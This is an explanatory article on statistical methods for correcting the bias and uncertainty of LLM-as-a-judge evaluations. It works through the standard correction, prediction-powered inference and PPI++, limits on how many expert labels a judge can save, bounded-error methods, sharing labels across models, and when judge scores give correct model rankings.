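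Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's responses, with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.40. The model's accuracy is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 72.7%. A response that the judge passed has a 0.95 × 0.727 / 0.80, or about 86%, chance of being correct. A response that it failed has about an 18% chance.

This judge overestimates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 89% and underestimates it for any model above that. At 89%, the number of correct responses it fails equals the number of incorrect responses it passes.

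### Errors in the judge's measured rates

Suppose the false positive rate of 0.40 comes from 50 responses that experts labelled wrong, of which the judge passed 20. The 95% interval for the true rate is 26% to 55%. At those two values, the formula gives accuracies of about 78% and 63%, even if the other numbers are exact. If the judge also passed 95 of 100 responses labelled correct, the 95% interval for the true positive rate is 89% to 98%, and that uncertainty alone moves the accuracy estimate between about 69% and 82%.

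The correction can be so imprecise that the judge isn't worth using. If an expert labels 150 randomly chosen responses, the share they mark correct estimates the model's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the judge estimates accuracy to within about 9 points, however many responses the judge grades.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than a simple count. Even in the most favourable case, where half of the responses are correct, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for greater precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

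### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on many unlabelled responses and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled ones. Suppose an expert labels 200 responses and finds 146 correct, while the judge passes 160 of them. The judge's pass rate is 7 percentage points too high. If it passes 78% of 10,000 other responses, the estimated accuracy is 71%.

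A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight, λ:

accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled responses − pass rate on labelled responses)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The method uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For a judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.40, that λ is about 0.67, so the estimate is 0.73 + 0.67 × (0.78 − 0.80), or 71.7%.

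If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels. The standard correction effectively raises λ as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction is equivalent to setting λ to one divided by the difference between the judge's two rates. That is 1.8 in this example, and it would be 10 for a judge whose rates differed by only 0.10.

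### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that a judge can contribute. With ρ for the correlation between the labels and the judge's verdicts, and an unlimited supply of verdicts, each label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.375, so 200 labels and the judge are as precise as 320 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better if it samples responses at random and ignores what the questions say.

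They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least 50% of the time but no more often than the answers of the model it grades. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. The most useful judge with this many errors would reject all 10 incorrect answers and 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness, ρ², would be 0.44, and each expert label would give as much precision as 1.8 labels without the judge.

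The standard correction is worth using only if ρ² is above the same threshold of one half. Below it, the labels alone give a more precise estimate, which is why the correction made the estimate from 150 labels worse.

Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were often smaller in practice. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible savings factor stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

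The limit is less strict if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to four. But people often most want to evaluate the strongest new models, and a better judge may not exist for them.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The proof by Dorner and colleagues covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to get an estimate that varies less between samples of labels. They estimate how often a model fails, so their judge flags bad responses instead of passing good ones. The judge's detection rate is the share of failures it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags.

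The method first uses the labels to limit the range of these two rates. If the judge flagged 17 of 20 labelled failures, for example, the method limits its detection rate to between about 72% and 91%. This range is a 75% credible interval, calculated by treating every rate as equally likely before seeing the labels. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the interval would be only about 6 percentage points wide.

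The method then looks for the failure rate, f, detection rate, d, and false alarm rate, a, that make all the data most probable. A labelled response falls into one of four groups:

| | Judge flags it | Judge doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | f × d | f × (1 − d) |
| Acceptable | (1 − f) × a | (1 − f) × (1 − a) |

Only the judge's verdict is known for an unlabelled response, so the probability of a flag is the sum of the first column, fd + (1 − f)a. An algorithm starts from the rates in the labelled sample and adjusts f, d and a in 200 small steps to make the observed counts more probable. If d or a goes outside its limits, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

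Without the limits, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues credit this result to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The limits matter when labels are scarce, because they keep the algorithm from producing implausible error rates.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two main human-labeled datasets. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified online comments as toxic or not, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each classification was wrong. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether responses from Alpaca-7B were unsafe. They repeatedly drew small sets of labels and compared each resulting estimate with the failure rate in the full dataset.

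The limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. An extended version sorted the responses into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest reductions when labels were few. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction has the same effect as adding about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction the same effect as adding about 43% more.

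In one simulation, most of the benefit came from using a judge at all. The true failure rate was 50%, and the judge had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With 50 expert labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the labels alone. The large-sample formula for PPI++ also gives 4.3.

The method did badly when failures were very rare. In another simulation, 1% of responses were failures, and the judge had a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. With 25 labels, the root mean squared error was 12 percentage points, whereas using the share of failures among the labels as the estimate would have had an error of about 2 points. A sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing no failures, in which case it gives no information about the detection rate.

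Shen and colleagues also showed that fixing the judge's rates at slightly wrong values can still improve the estimate when there are few labels, because the estimate varies less. With many labels, it makes the estimate worse because the bias remains. If failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in the false alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the detection rate.

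### Using one model's labels for another

Someone who has paid for labels on one model's responses may want to reuse the judge error rates estimated from those labels to grade a second model. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

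| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's pass rates, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Standard correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Standard correction, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

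Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's true positive rate on biology exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 for Qwen's responses and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this difference, so it magnified the error from using the same rates for both models.

PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval, which then ran from 9.0 to 19.5 points and still excluded the true difference.

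Fiedler recommends measuring the difference between the judge's two rates separately for each model before sharing labels. This would have revealed the problem in biology. In mathematics, the check showed no clear difference between the models, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that didn't exist. So passing the check is not enough to justify sharing labels when the models are nearly equal.

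### When a judge's scores give the right ranking

Ranking models requires less information than measuring their accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, showed that a pass-or-fail judge's scores can reveal the correct ranking without any labels if the judge has the same error rates for every model and passes correct responses more often than incorrect ones. A model's pass rate then rises with its accuracy, so with enough questions the more accurate model has the higher pass rate. If each judge has the same error rates for every model except itself, two judges and at least four models are enough to recover the ranking.

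A judge can break both conditions when it grades models that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks every extra correct answer as wrong and every shared mistake as right, so A scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of 95. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers every question that the judge answers correctly.

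With three or more score levels, the ranking can be impossible to determine even if the judge treats every model alike and has graded an unlimited number of responses. Suppose it gives these scores to 100 responses from each of two models:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Suppose a judge's scores for models A and B both average 2.2, and that half of A's responses and a quarter of B's deserve a 2. If the judge's only mistake is giving a 3 to one in five of the responses that deserve a 2, the true averages are 2.10 for A and 2.15 for B, so B is better. If its only mistake is giving a 1 to one in five of them, the true averages are 2.30 for A and 2.25 for B, so A is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, but expert labels on a few responses that deserve a 2 could show which mistake it makes.

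Vossler and colleagues suggest stating any assumptions about the judge's errors and testing how the ranking changes under different assumptions. In some of their tests, this made the uncertainty ranges much more likely to contain the truth.

### Single responses and new questions

All these corrections estimate averages. The 0.86 probability in the first example is an average over all the responses that the judge passes, which could include very different groups. If 80% of the passed responses answer easy questions and 95% of those are correct, while only 50% of the passed responses to hard questions are correct, the average is 0.86. Someone who asks a hard question and is told that the response has a 0.86 probability of being correct will trust it too much. Separate estimates for easy and hard questions would help, but each would need its own expert labels.

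The corrections also assume that the labelled questions resemble the new ones, but each correction needs different things to stay the same. The standard correction still works if accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two rates don't. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones, and accuracy falls from 73% on the labelled questions to 40% on new ones. The judge would pass 62% of the new responses, and the standard correction would give the right answer, 40%. Ordinary PPI would subtract 7 points, the judge's overestimate on the labelled questions, and give 55%. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, only the standard correction remained unbiased after such a change.

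But a judge's error rates often change on harder questions, because it can't answer as many of them itself. If its false positive rate rose from 0.40 to 0.60 on the new questions, it would pass 74% of the responses. The standard correction, using the old rate, would then estimate an accuracy of 62% instead of the true 40%. This change couldn't be detected from the pass rate, because 74% is also possible with the old rates. Only a pass rate below 40% or above 95% would suggest that the rates had changed, because the formula would give an accuracy below zero or above 100%.

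The remedy is to have experts label a random sample of responses to the new questions. For open problems, experts may be able to verify or refute only some of the responses. Those are unlikely to be a random sample, so the judge's error rates on them may not hold for the rest.
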